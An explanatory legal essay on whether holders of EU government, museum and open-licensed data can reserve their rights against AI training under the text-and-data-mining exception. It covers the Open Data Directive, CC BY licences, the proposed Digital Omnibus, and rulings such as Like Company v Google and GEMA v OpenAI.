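# Opting out of AI training under the EU text-and-data-mining exception, compared with open licences for government data

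## The two rules and what control over training would mean

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and correlations. The EU has had general copyright rules for TDM since 2019, and companies that train large AI models on material from the web now depend on them. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for mining, unless the rightholder (the owner of the copyright, related right or database right) has expressly reserved that use. Lawyers usually call this an opt-out. Most government data is instead published under an open licence, in which the publisher permits every use by everyone in advance.

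A statistical office, a museum or a volunteer mapping project may want its data re-used as widely as possible and still object to a company training a commercial model on it. How much reserving its rights could help depends first on why training needs permission.

### Why training needs permission or an exception

Developers cannot train a model on a web page without copying it, and they normally copy it several times. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* (May 2025) describes how developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and build filtered or altered versions. Filtering removes duplicates and poor-quality pages. Cleaning removes navigation buttons and social media counters, and sometimes the name of the author or copyright owner. Developers also merge datasets. The Pile, a dataset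 used to train a number of language models, combines 22 smaller ones, some sampled more heavily than others, so the same document can appear more than once.

Once the dataset is assembled, training software repeatedly compares the model's output with examples from it and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that the finished model holds no copy of the data. News and music publishers responded with examples of near-verbatim output, and the Office pointed to a study in which one model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile, a dataset of over 200 million documents. Copyright already applies to the copies developers make while assembling the dataset, whatever the model retains, so this dispute matters less for a reservation than it may seem.

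The American report concerns US law, but the engineering is the same in Europe, and EU law defines copying very widely. The InfoSoc Directive (2001/29) gives rightholders control over reproduction that is "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent". If a database took substantial investment, a separate database right lets its maker prevent others from extracting its contents. Maciej Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's Court of Justice in its first case on generative AI that training on protected works involves acts of reproduction. Such opinions do not bind the Court.

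Rights of this kind require prior consent, so anyone who wants to copy needs either the rightholder's permission or an exception in the law. Copyright does not protect mere facts, however, and an older exception allows certain temporary copies, though it may not cover a dataset that developers store and re-use. Margoni and Kretschmer (2021), in *A deeper look into the EU Text and Data Mining exceptions*, argued that nobody should need an exception to extract information from a work, and that the EU had made the whole field of data-driven AI dependent on one. EU legislators instead wrote exceptions, for the sake of legal certainty.

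### Articles 3 and 4

*Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) contains both exceptions and obliges member states to put them into national law. Article 2(2) defines text and data mining (TDM) as "any automated analytical technique" that people use on digital text and data to produce information, and it gives patterns, trends and correlations as examples. Margoni and Kretschmer read this definition as broad enough to cover most current and future machine learning. The terms of the two exceptions differ as follows.

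| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any, including commercial |
| Access | Lawful access | Lawful access |
| Keeping copies | With appropriate security, for research purposes, including checking results | For as long as the mining requires |
| Effect of a reservation | None | The exception no longer applies |
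| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | No such protection for the miner |

Universities, research institutes, public libraries, museums and archives can use Article 3, as can hospitals that carry out research. A research organisation must either work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It may work with a private partner and use the partner's tools, but it does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. The limits of this definition are unclear, partly because EU legislation does little to formally define "scientific research", as *Mission without definition no more* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog notes.

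Lawful access can come from a subscription, an open access policy or some other legitimate route, and it includes content that anyone can read online for free, such as an ordinary public web page. A reservation on such a page withdraws only the permission to mine it and leaves it open to every reader, whereas a paywall denies lawful access to anyone who has not paid.

Research organisations may mine despite a reservation because legislators worried about researchers who had paid for access to journals and then found that the licence excluded mining. In the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), the legislators describe uncertainty about the right to mine as a threat to Europe's position in research. They also call the likely harm to rightholders minimal, since only bodies engaged in scientific research benefit, so they advise member states against compensation. Rightholders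 may protect the security and integrity of their servers, for instance by checking IP addresses, but only as far as that purpose requires. An opt-out will therefore not help a data holder keep a published dataset away from university researchers.

Commercial developers depend on Article 4, whose exception stops applying once rightholders have "expressly reserved" the use of their works "in an appropriate manner". For content on the public web, the article gives machine-readable means as an example. Recital 18 mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions, and litigants have since disputed which wording is sufficient. After a valid reservation, the developer needs a licence. If the rightholder makes no valid reservation, the developer may copy without the permission copyright normally requires, and without paying, because Article 4 contains no right to payment.

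Both exceptions cover only reproduction and extraction. Neither allows a miner to publish the copies, so it is unclear whether researchers may share a training dataset. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission from the organisation behind the best-known open licences, proposes extending Article 3 to cover such sharing.

### How the commercial exception came about

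The Commission's draft directive contained only one mandatory exception for text and data mining, which covered non-commercial research organisations and heritage institutions but not commercial miners. According to the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, the Dutch delegation to the Council's working group, where national governments negotiate, proposed a second exception that would allow commercial mining on conditions. The Council added it as an option for member states, and the European Parliament then made it compulsory.

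That history helps to explain the opt-out. Recital 18 refers both to encouraging innovation in the private sector and to keeping rightholders able to license their works, and the opt-out was meant to allow both. The drafters had data analysis in general in mind, since the recital lists purposes such as government services, complex business decisions and the development of new applications or technologies. It does not name generative models, although Hugenholtz already noted that much of AI's development would depend on mining.

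He disliked the result because he thought it left for-profit miners at the mercy of content owners and put European developers at a disadvantage against American ones, who could rely on fair use, the flexible US copyright defence. He wondered whether Europe might have done better with no TDM exception at all. Owners have that power, which a data holder might welcome, only if developers look for reservations and act on them. In 2019 the only legal pressure to do so was the prospect of a copyright suit.

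### The duty in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, added a regulatory duty for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. Like Article 4, the duty was added late in the legislative process. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (2023) describes it as a new element in the political compromise of December 2023. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law. In particular, Article 53(1)(c) requires them to "identify and comply with" reservations under Article 4(3), "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Article 53(1)(d) also requires them to publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the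 Act's documentation requirements, but not from these two obligations.

Both rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Negotiators kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcement when they revised other parts of the Act in May 2026, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

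Copyright is territorial, and a company can train its model in a country with looser rules. But under Recital 106 of the Act, as reprinted by the web standards body W3C in *Useful extracts from the EU CDSM Directive*, any provider that places a model on the EU market should comply with the duty wherever the copying took place. In principle, a reservation on a Slovenian archive's website should therefore count for a model trained in Texas.

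The duty is weaker than it first looks, however, because it requires providers to have a policy. Under recital 108, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 108*, the Commission's AI Office monitors whether providers have met their obligations without checking the training data work by work. Providers may demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories to its copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu publishes in full, promise among other things to respect paywalls, answer complaints from rightholders and obey robots.txt, the file that sets out where crawlers may go on a website. The chapter states that signing it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts.

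### The open licence

With an open licence, the rightholder instead gives everyone permission once to use, change and share the material for any purpose, at most on conditions such as naming the source. Re-users don't have to ask, and their crawlers don't have to search for an opt-out signal. A schoolteacher, a rival agency and an AI company all receive the same terms. Recital 82 of the European Union directive preserves the freedom to grant free licences "for the benefit of any users", and separate open-data legislation pushes public bodies towards them. The publisher gains reach and re-users gain certainty, but the publisher gives up the power to refuse anyone. A developer that keeps to the licence has the rightholder's permission and does not need the Article 4 exception, so a reservation on openly licensed data may have very little effect.

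### Six questions about control

Commentators disagree about how much the opt-out helps rightholders. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief with funding from Meta, presents it as a balanced arrangement that lets rightholders keep control of their work, provided the law sets clear criteria for a valid reservation and reservations follow a machine-readable standard. *The text and data mining opt-out in Article 4(3) CDSMD* (Ziaja, 2024) doubts that it strengthens rightholders at all and finds it unclear how to make a reservation in practice. The Commission has also reopened the subject, asking rightholders and AI providers for their views by 3 November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

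Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which can mean a legal right or an effect on what companies do. Six narrower questions make control easier to test, though some matter more than others. If a crawler ignores a data holder's opt-out signal, the holder may still win in court. But a holder with no right to reserve has no copyright claim, however good its signal is.

1. Does the data holder own a right that it can reserve? Article 4(3) speaks of rightholders, and keeping or publishing a dataset does not make anyone a rightholder. A library may hold works whose copyright belongs to others. A table of temperatures may consist of facts that nobody owns, unless the database right covers the collection as a whole.

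2. Can the holder express the choice finely enough? An archive might welcome search engines and public-interest projects and refuse only commercial training, or accept training in return for attribution. The legal definition of TDM draws none of these lines. The European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), in *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025), lists limited granularity among the main weaknesses of robots.txt, the tool that most rightholders reach for first.

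3. Do developers recognise the signal? The EUIPO found no single standard, only a mixture of legal declarations and technical protocols. Recital 18 accepts website terms and conditions as a machine-readable means, yet most crawlers do not process them, according to IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance*. Creative Commons complains both that there is no agreed standard and that developers do not respect the tools that exist. It proposes an EU registry of opt-outs.

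4. Does the signal survive copying? Some reservations belong to a web address and others to the work itself. When somebody copies a dataset to another site, the first kind stays behind. The second kind can disappear during cleaning, given that developers sometimes remove ownership information along with other repetitive text. Companies also train on collections that third parties have crawled. The code of practice sets out no crawling commitments for data of that sort and leaves it to general copyright law.

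5. Can anyone detect a breach? Rightholders rarely see the training data. The public summary under the AI Act should help, but it describes content in general terms and the AI Office does not look for individual works. The case before the Court of Justice shows the difficulty. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, alleged that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, and Szpunar concluded that nothing supported the assumption.

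6. Does a remedy or a bargain follow? The EUIPO describes the reservation measures that it studied as purely informative: none of them enforces anything. Their value lies in what comes after, whether a court order, damages or a licence. The EUIPO regards effective opt-outs as a precondition for a licensing market, and Hugenholtz, in the Wolters Kluwer article, foresaw such a market in 2019, though he expected most content owners to have no incentive to charge for mining or prohibit it. Public bodies and open-data projects may want something other than a fee, such as attribution, a contribution to server costs or a say in how companies use the data. For them a reservation is useful only if a developer would rather agree to such terms than do without the dataset.

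## What the law lets holders of government and open data reserve

To opt its data out of AI training, a public body needs a right to reserve and the freedom to use that right. It often lacks that freedom, because EU law obliges public bodies to let everyone re-use most of what they publish. A ministry can therefore own the copyright in a report but have no lawful way to use it against an AI company. Museums have more freedom than ministries but less than newspaper publishers, which have no such obligation.

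### The duty to allow re-use

The main law is the Open Data Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2019/1024*, 2019). Article 3 requires member states to ensure that people and companies can re-use public documents for commercial or non-commercial purposes. A "document" is any content in any medium, including spreadsheets, maps and live feeds from traffic sensors. National access rules still determine what the public may see, and the directive makes most of that material re-usable.

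In the recitals, legislators give AI as a reason for revising the 2003 rules and mention machine learning among the technologies that build new services by combining data. So it would be hard to argue that "commercial purposes" excludes model training.

Article 8 allows public bodies to attach conditions to re-use only if they are objective, proportionate, non-discriminatory and justified by a public interest objective. The conditions must not restrict re-use unnecessarily or be used to restrict competition. Under Recital 44, a licence might cover matters such as naming the source, leaving the document unaltered or protecting personal data, and open licences should eventually become common practice across the EU. Member states that use licences must provide standard ones in a digital form that software can process.

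Under Article 11, conditions must also be the same for comparable categories of re-use. A body may charge commercial users more than non-commercial ones, and public bodies may exchange documents free of charge for their public tasks even if others have to pay. Article 12 rules out most exclusive deals, so a mapping agency generally cannot sell one AI company the sole right to train on its maps. The main exceptions are for public-interest services that need exclusivity and for digitising cultural collections, where a private partner may normally have exclusive rights for up to ten years.

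Re-use of public-sector data is free in principle, although a body may recover the marginal cost of supplying it. Libraries, museums, archives and bodies that have to earn a substantial part of their budget may charge more, but their income may not exceed their costs plus a reasonable return, which the directive caps at five percentage points above the European Central Bank's fixed interest rate. These limits would still apply to a public body with a valid reservation, so it could not set its price by what AI developers were willing to pay.

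A developer can also challenge a refusal. Most public bodies have 20 working days to answer a request for re-use, or 40 if the request is complex. If they refuse, they must give their reasons and explain how to seek redress, which must include the option of a binding decision from an impartial reviewer.

### Who falls outside the duty

The directive excludes much material and sometimes lets the holder choose. These differences largely determine which holders could refuse the use of their data for AI training.

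| Material | What the directive requires | Who might refuse training |
|---|---|---|
| A public body's own documents | Re-use for any purpose | Nobody, or the body within narrow limits |
| Documents in which third parties hold copyright or related rights | Nothing | The third party |
| Works in which a library, museum or archive owns the rights | Re-use on the directive's terms, if the institution allows re-use at all | The institution |
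| Documents of state-controlled companies, for instance in water, energy or transport | Re-use on the directive's terms, if the company allows re-use at all | The company, if it owns the rights |
| Publicly funded research data already in a public repository | Re-use for any purpose, taking existing rights into account | Possibly the owners of those existing rights |
| Documents of public broadcasters, theatres and orchestras | Nothing | Whoever owns the rights |

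The exclusion for third-party material matters most in practice. A ministry may publish a study by a consultancy that kept its copyright, or a brochure with an agency's photograph. The ministry has no duty to open that material and usually no right to reserve it either. A public body that refuses a request for this reason must name the rightholder, if it knows who that is, so the developer can ask them. Libraries, museums and archives do not have to name the rightholder.

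### Bare facts and the database right

Much government data consists of facts, which copyright does not protect. A developer who copies only the fact that 12 millimetres of rain fell on Ljubljana on a given day needs no exception. A reservation only withdraws an exception, so it has no effect here. *Creative Commons Statement on the Opt-Out Exception Regime* (Lazarova, Margoni and colleagues, 2021) similarly states that a person who mines a work without exercising any exclusive right does not need the work's licence.

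But developers rarely copy only facts. A crawler that fetches a weather service's page also takes the forecaster's commentary and perhaps a chart. The threshold for copyright is low (as few as 11 consecutive words can meet it), and the database right covers even unoriginal collections. Margoni and Kretschmer argue that, as a result, EU law has put much knowledge that used to be free under exclusive rights.

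Under Article 1(6) of the Open Data Directive, public sector bodies may not exercise the database right to prevent re-use, or to restrict it beyond the limits that the directive sets. This applies even to a large table of measurements, for which the database right would be the obvious right to reserve. Public sector bodies do keep the right itself, and the Council of the EU (2018) explained in a note written during the drafting that the directive did not aim to take it away. They could presumably still use it to enforce a condition that Article 8 allows, such as naming the source.

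The bar in Article 1(6) applies only to public sector bodies. The article does not mention state-controlled companies, so a publicly owned railway may have more freedom to reserve rights in its timetable data than the transport ministry that supervises it. A private company or volunteer project that built a database through substantial investment can reserve its database right in full.

Copyright does not cover the figures in a typical statistical release, and the statistical office may not use the database right to prevent re-use of the collection. The office can reserve only its copyright in the accompanying text, illustrations and perhaps an original selection or arrangement of the data. Some member states narrow this further by giving no copyright in laws and other official texts.

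### Datasets that must carry an open licence

For some data, EU law prescribes the licence as well as limiting the conditions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/138* (2023) lists "high-value datasets" in six categories: geospatial data, earth observation and environment, meteorology, statistics, companies and company ownership, and mobility. The statistics include consumer price indices, GDP, government debt, population, unemployment and nights spent in tourist accommodation, but not the underlying microdata. The geospatial data include addresses, buildings and land parcels. The rules have applied in all member states since 2024, according to *High value datasets*, a page on the EU's official data portal, data.europa.eu.

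Article 4(3) requires public bodies to publish these datasets under CC0, CC BY 4.0, or an equivalent or less restrictive open licence. CC0 is a Creative Commons tool that gives up the publisher's rights as far as the law allows, while CC BY 4.0 permits every use and asks for attribution. The terms must allow "unrestricted re-use", apart from a requirement to credit the licensor. An equivalent licence may add small requirements, such as stating when the publisher last updated the data, provided that they do not restrict what people can do with the data.

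A reservation against TDM is very hard to fit into that wording, and a public body can't easily put it elsewhere. The body must offer high-value data through an application programming interface (API), which lets software request data directly, and the API's terms of use must be compatible with the open licence. Terms that forbade AI training would conflict with this rule. The body does publish its own criteria for the API's performance and capacity, and a limit on requests per minute might well be acceptable if the API still meets users' reasonable needs. Such a limit would help an agency whose servers are overloaded by crawlers, but a company could still collect all the data over time.

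The United Kingdom's Open Government Licence, which the National Archives publishes for use across the British public sector, follows much the same model. It permits copying, adaptation and commercial use if the user acknowledges the source, but it doesn't cover personal data or third-party material. The UK left the EU before the deadline for putting Article 4 into national law and never adopted it, so a British ministry has no such exception to opt out of when a company copies its data in the UK. A developer hardly needs an exception, though, because the licence already permits the copying.

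### Can a public body reserve its rights anyway?

Suppose a transport ministry publishes illustrated road safety reports that are not on the high-value list, and it owns the copyright in the text and pictures. Can it lawfully add a machine-readable reservation to its website?

The case for letting public bodies opt out starts with Article 4(3), which gives the opt-out to "rightholders" without excluding public ones. According to recital 54 of the Open Data Directive, public bodies keep their copyright and may exercise it within the directive's limits. The directive's prohibition in Article 1(6) covers only the database right, and legislators could have extended it to copyright if they had wanted to.

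There is also a technical argument, which I find more persuasive than the appeal to ownership, if only for a modest kind of reservation.

When a public body reserves its rights, developers need a licence instead of relying on the exception, and the directive allows public bodies to use licences. The ministry can therefore reserve its rights without refusing training. If it offers everyone a free standard licence that requires attribution, anybody can still train on the reports, and the only condition it has secured is attribution, which recital 44 expressly mentions.

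The case against a ministry's opt-out rests mainly on the directive's purpose. Training a commercial model is a commercial re-use, which Article 3 protects. A ministry that reserved its rights and then refused to license them would block a whole class of re-use, and it would have to show that a public interest objective justified this. It might cite models that garble official safety advice, since the recital accepts conditions on proper use and non-alteration. But a narrower condition, such as barring developers from presenting altered text as the ministry's own, would interfere less with re-use, so a complete ban would probably be disproportionate. Recital 54 also advises public bodies to exercise their copyright in a way that facilitates re-use.

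A selective reservation must also comply with the rule against discrimination. If the ministry blocked one company's crawler but admitted a competitor's, it would be treating comparable re-users differently. It could try to argue that training a general-purpose model is a different category of re-use from building a road safety app. The directive does not define "comparable categories", and its examples concern different prices, not refusals.

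A public body probably cannot use a reservation to stop AI developers from using documents it must open, though it can probably use one to direct them to a fair standard licence. The Open Data Directive does not mention TDM reservations, and no court appears to have decided the question. The answer could also vary by country, because member states may adopt rules more generous to re-users than the directive's.

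Even an unlawful reservation could have some effect while it remains in place, because a cautious developer might skip the ministry's website rather than argue about the directive. A developer that wanted the reports could request them formally. It could also copy them and, if the ministry sued, argue that the ministry had no power to refuse.

### What a CC BY licence does to a reservation

Volunteer projects and private publishers have no duty under the Open Data Directive, but many choose the same licences as public bodies. Creative Commons holds that none of its licences amounts to a reservation under Article 4, including those that forbid commercial use or adaptations, though some licensors assume that the licences with conditions do. Lazarova and seven other contributors set out the Creative Commons position in the December 2021 statement.

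Under section 2(a)(2) of CC BY 4.0, the licence "does not apply" where a copyright exception applies to someone's use, and the user need not comply with its terms. Section 8 adds that nobody should interpret the licence as restricting a use that the law already permits. Article 4 is such an exception, so as long as it covers the training, the developer can ignore the licence. Lazarova and colleagues also argue that, because publishers use these licences to permit more than copyright does by default, it would be odd if choosing one left the public with fewer freedoms than an ordinary copyright notice.

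A publisher can add a separate reservation, for instance in its website's metadata. The licence then applies instead of the exception, so the effect of the reservation depends on the licence's terms.

| Terms on the work | Commercial training without a reservation | Commercial training with a valid separate reservation |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY | The exception permits it | The licence permits it, subject to attribution |
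| CC BY-NC (no commercial use) | The exception permits it | The developer needs further permission |
| CC BY-SA (adaptations must carry the same licence) or CC BY-ND (no sharing of adaptations) | The exception permits it | The licence permits it, but its conditions may matter if the result counts as an adaptation |
| All rights reserved | The exception permits it | The developer needs permission |

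A reservation therefore has legal effect against commercial developers when the work is under CC BY-NC, but almost none when it is under CC BY. Lazarova and colleagues consider that a reservation that tried to override the licence's permission would be incompatible with the licence and invalid. The permission is also irrevocable, so a publisher cannot withdraw it from people who already have the data. It can only stop offering the data or offer future versions on other terms.

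This is Creative Commons' interpretation, and courts don't have to follow it. The wording of the licence strongly supports it where a publisher has applied plain CC BY. A notice such as "CC BY 4.0, but no AI training" is harder to interpret. A court might disregard the AI restriction, or it might conclude that the publisher never offered CC BY.

The attribution condition in CC BY has no effect on AI training that the text-and-data-mining exception covers. A publisher that wants to use the licence to require credit from AI companies first has to reserve its rights against text and data mining, even though that looks like the opposite of openness.

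Even then, the condition requires little of a company training a model. Section 3 of CC BY 4.0 requires attribution from people who share the material with the public, including in modified form. A company that downloads a dataset and trains on it internally has not shared it. If the company publishes the training dataset, it must credit the source. If its model reproduces a long passage from a licensed report, there is a good argument that it must credit the source then too. Whether distributing the model itself counts as sharing the works is less clear, and the answer may depend on how much of them the model has memorised. The licence does not require credit when a chatbot only states a fact, such as last month's inflation rate. CC BY therefore offers little help to publishers that mainly want AI systems to name their sources.

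### Three datasets

The same crawler could collect a ministry's price statistics, a city museum's photographs and a newspaper's archive from the public web, but the law lets their holders reserve very different rights.

The ministry publishes monthly consumer price indices under CC BY 4.0. The indices are on the high-value list, so the ministry had to choose CC BY or an equally open licence. Nobody can refuse AI training on them, because the individual figures are facts, Article 1(6) prevents the ministry from using the database right to block re-use, and the licence permits the copying. If the ministry added a reservation, it could at most require credit when someone republished a substantial part of the tables.

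Whether the museum can reserve rights in its photographs depends on who owns the copyright. Many museums hold prints whose copyright still belongs to the photographer or the photographer's heirs, who can reserve their rights and refuse commercial training. Owning or scanning the prints does not entitle the museum to do so in its own name, although the photographer could authorise it to act. The directive imposes no duty to open these pictures.

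The museum may own the copyright in other photographs because its own staff took them. Article 3(2) lets a museum decide whether to allow re-use of such works at all, so it may reserve its rights and refuse. Once it allows re-use, it has to follow the rules on conditions and discrimination. It is unclear whether a museum could allow every re-use except AI training without a public interest justification.

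A museum may also have bought the copyright from the photographer. Under recital 55 of the directive, a picture held by a library, museum or archive counts as third-party material if a third party first owned the rights and they have not expired. The museum can reserve the right it bought, and the directive does not limit how it does so. It therefore has more freedom to reserve rights in photographs whose copyright it bought than in those its own employees took.

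The newspaper has the strongest position because it is a private publisher, not a public sector body, so the Open Data Directive does not apply to its archive. It can reserve its copyright in the articles and any database right in the archive as a whole. EU law also gives press publishers a separate right in their publications, but that right lasts only two years, so it adds little for an archive. The publisher still has to check what it owns, because freelance writers and picture agencies may have kept their rights and the oldest issues may be out of copyright. If a public library hosts the archive, the publisher's rights remain third-party rights, and the library has no duty to open the articles.

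A reservation by the museum or the newspaper would still not bind university researchers, but either can leave material offline or put it behind a paywall. The ministry can do neither with the price statistics.

### Different terms for very large companies

The rules for public bodies may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. It would merge the Open Data Directive into the Data Act, an existing regulation on access to data, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. It would also depart from the principle of one licence for everyone.

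The new Article 32r(4), reproduced in COMMUNIA's *Digital Omnibus*, would let public bodies set special conditions for "very large enterprises". These conditions would have to be proportionate and based on objective criteria, such as a company's economic power, its ability to acquire data or its status as a "gatekeeper" under the EU's competition rules for large online platforms. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text that member states discussed in the summer, indicates in recital 25 that the conditions could concern fees or "the purposes of re-use".

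The reference to purposes could matter a great deal for AI training. A mapping agency could perhaps let a start-up train on its data but refuse the same use to one of the largest technology companies. It could base the distinction on company size, without having to show that training is a special category of re-use. Current law seems to rule out treating the two companies differently.

A special condition needs some legal basis to bind the large company, either a right in the data or a contract that the company accepts, for example when it registers for an API. And if everyone else still receives the data under CC BY, the company can get it from anyone who republishes it, which CC BY allows. To prevent this, the agency would have to forbid others from passing the data on freely, and then it would no longer be using an open licence.

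COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, objects for a related reason. Its *What the Digital Omnibus means for Open Data* (2026) predicts that public bodies would replace open licences with conditional ones, and that projects such as Wikimedia's could then no longer combine the data with other sources. It proposes dropping the special licence conditions and charging very large companies more, for instance for access to an API. This would protect the open licence and give public bodies money instead of a power to refuse, but a company could avoid the charge by finding a copy elsewhere.

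The definition of a very large enterprise is also contentious. The compromise text from the Council of the EU would let member states specify it further. In comments to the Council, the Czech government argued against separate national definitions, which could subject a company to special conditions in one country and ordinary ones in another.

The critics have had some success in the European Parliament. A draft opinion for the legal affairs committee (2026) accepts the aim of correcting imbalances of economic power, but warns against fragmented licensing and seeks to preserve standard and open licences. The civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Over the summer, members tabled amendments to Article 32r(4) and other provisions. *Ανοιχτές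 άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026), an article from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, describes them as encouraging. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported in early October that the camps in Parliament were still far apart on the package as a whole.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and will then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. As of December 2026, the Open Data Directive remains in force, and public bodies have no special power to refuse the largest AI companies.

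## How courts have read the exception and the reservation

Even a museum or publisher that owns its rights and is free to use them depends on how judges read Article 4. If training a generative model is not text and data mining, developers need permission even from rightholders who never opted out. If it is, they need permission from rightholders who have validly reserved their rights. European courts have decided only a handful of cases on either point, and several of those concerned ordinary scraping. The EU's highest court has not ruled yet.

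### Like Company v Google

The case before the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) began with a July 2023 article on one of Like Company's Hungarian news sites. It reported that the singer Kozsó still dreamed of bringing dolphins to an aquarium beside Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the answer included a 25-metre pool and critics who feared the dolphins would not adapt, neither of which was in the article.

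Like Company sued over the chatbot's answers and the training of the models behind it. The Hungarian court referred four questions, listed in the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). Two concern whether training involves reproduction and, if so, whether the Article 4 exception covers it.

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advised the Court to declare both questions inadmissible because they were hypothetical. The case lacked evidence that Google had trained on these articles. Rijo notes that Like Company also confirmed at the hearing that it was not claiming copyright in them. It relied only on the separate right of press publishers, which covers the online use of their publications, and Szpunar does not regard training as an online use. A photographer who sued for copyright infringement would not have to show an online use, because copyright covers reproduction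 of any kind, but would still have to show that the developer had copied the photographs.

Szpunar discussed training anyway, for completeness. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he concluded that training involves reproduction and that the exception generally permits it. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports two limits. Developers must have lawful access, so they may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection. They must also respect valid reservations.

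Advocate General Szpunar's opinion is the most authoritative statement so far that Article 4 applies to generative AI, but its legal weight is modest. He warned that on the hypothetical matters he would sometimes give "a provisional view only" and might refine it in later cases. The Court often follows its advocates general, but if it follows Szpunar completely, it will decline to answer the training questions, and the point will stay open until another case arrives. The judges are deliberating and have not set a date for the judgment.

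Some scholars would welcome a narrow ruling. The European Copyright Society, a group of independent academics, said the facts in the reference were unclear and urged the Court to be cautious, because the ruling could affect far more than one publisher's complaint.

### Whether training counts as mining

The argument for applying Article 4 to training starts from the directive's broad definition of mining. Training software analyses text automatically and records patterns and correlations. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the case law, argues that the definition covers both collecting lawfully accessible data into a training corpus and copying that data while developing the model. EU legislators seem to have assumed that the exception applies to training, since the AI Act tells providers of general-purpose models to comply with reservations under Article 4(3). That instruction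 would make little sense if the exception had nothing to do with training.

Courts had already read the definition of text and data mining broadly for other technologies. According to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, the Budapest Court of Appeal applied it to large-scale web scraping and indexing.

In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio (2026) goes further than Szpunar in the developers' favour. He argues that training as such is not reproduction, because the model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. If a court disagreed, he would still apply Article 4 unless there was a valid opt-out. His main argument would weaken reservations considerably, though they would still matter for the copies developers make when they download and clean the data.

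Critics reply that the drafters had in mind activities such as mining ten thousand medical papers for drug interactions, where the researcher wants information about drugs and has little interest in how the papers are written. A generative model also learns from how works are expressed, and its output can compete with them. IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that the exceptions do not permit all unlicensed AI development.

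The three-step test in that title is a general limit on copyright exceptions. An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Opponents of free training rely mostly on the second and third conditions. They argue that large numbers of machine-made articles, pictures and songs reduce demand for human work even when no single output copies anything, an effect they call market dilution.

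Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* advises against building the case on market dilution. A finding of conflict would remove the exception for generative training, but it would not automatically help authors, and developers might train on open access resources instead. Without the exception, developers would lose free use of ordinary web pages but keep the permission that comes with an open licence, so openly licensed government data would become more attractive to them. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that the rightholder would have to prove unreasonable prejudice in the individual case, which takes economic analysis.

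Szpunar concluded that training passes all three steps, though he accepted some facts that favour publishers. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, found that Szpunar acknowledges an existing market for training licences and expects free training to reduce licensing revenue. But Szpunar also noted that individual licensing would carry considerable transaction costs and that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such.

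Schrepel counted 34 points in which Szpunar makes a claim about the market, and 18 of them cite no source. Schrepel does not think the missing sources make the claims wrong, and he regards several as standard. But the conclusion on the three-step test depends partly on economic facts, so a court that heard expert evidence about lost revenue could reach a different conclusion.

The opt-out is probably the best support for the argument that the exception leaves normal exploitation intact. A rightholder who can withdraw a work from mining can also sell a licence to mine it, so free training on everyone else's works need not destroy the market. The argument would be much weaker if developers could routinely miss or ignore reservations.

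### Memorised lyrics

The Munich Regional Court was stricter in *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, had shown that ChatGPT produced the lyrics of well-known German songs largely word for word when given simple prompts. The court inferred that the model had memorised them, and it treated the lyrics in the model's parameters as copies.

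The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies developers make while assembling a dataset for analysis, but considered that lyrics remaining in the finished model go beyond what analysis requires. *Text and data mining for AI training*, an overview by the Nordic law firm Hannes Snellman, therefore treats the ruling as being about memorisation that goes beyond text and data mining.

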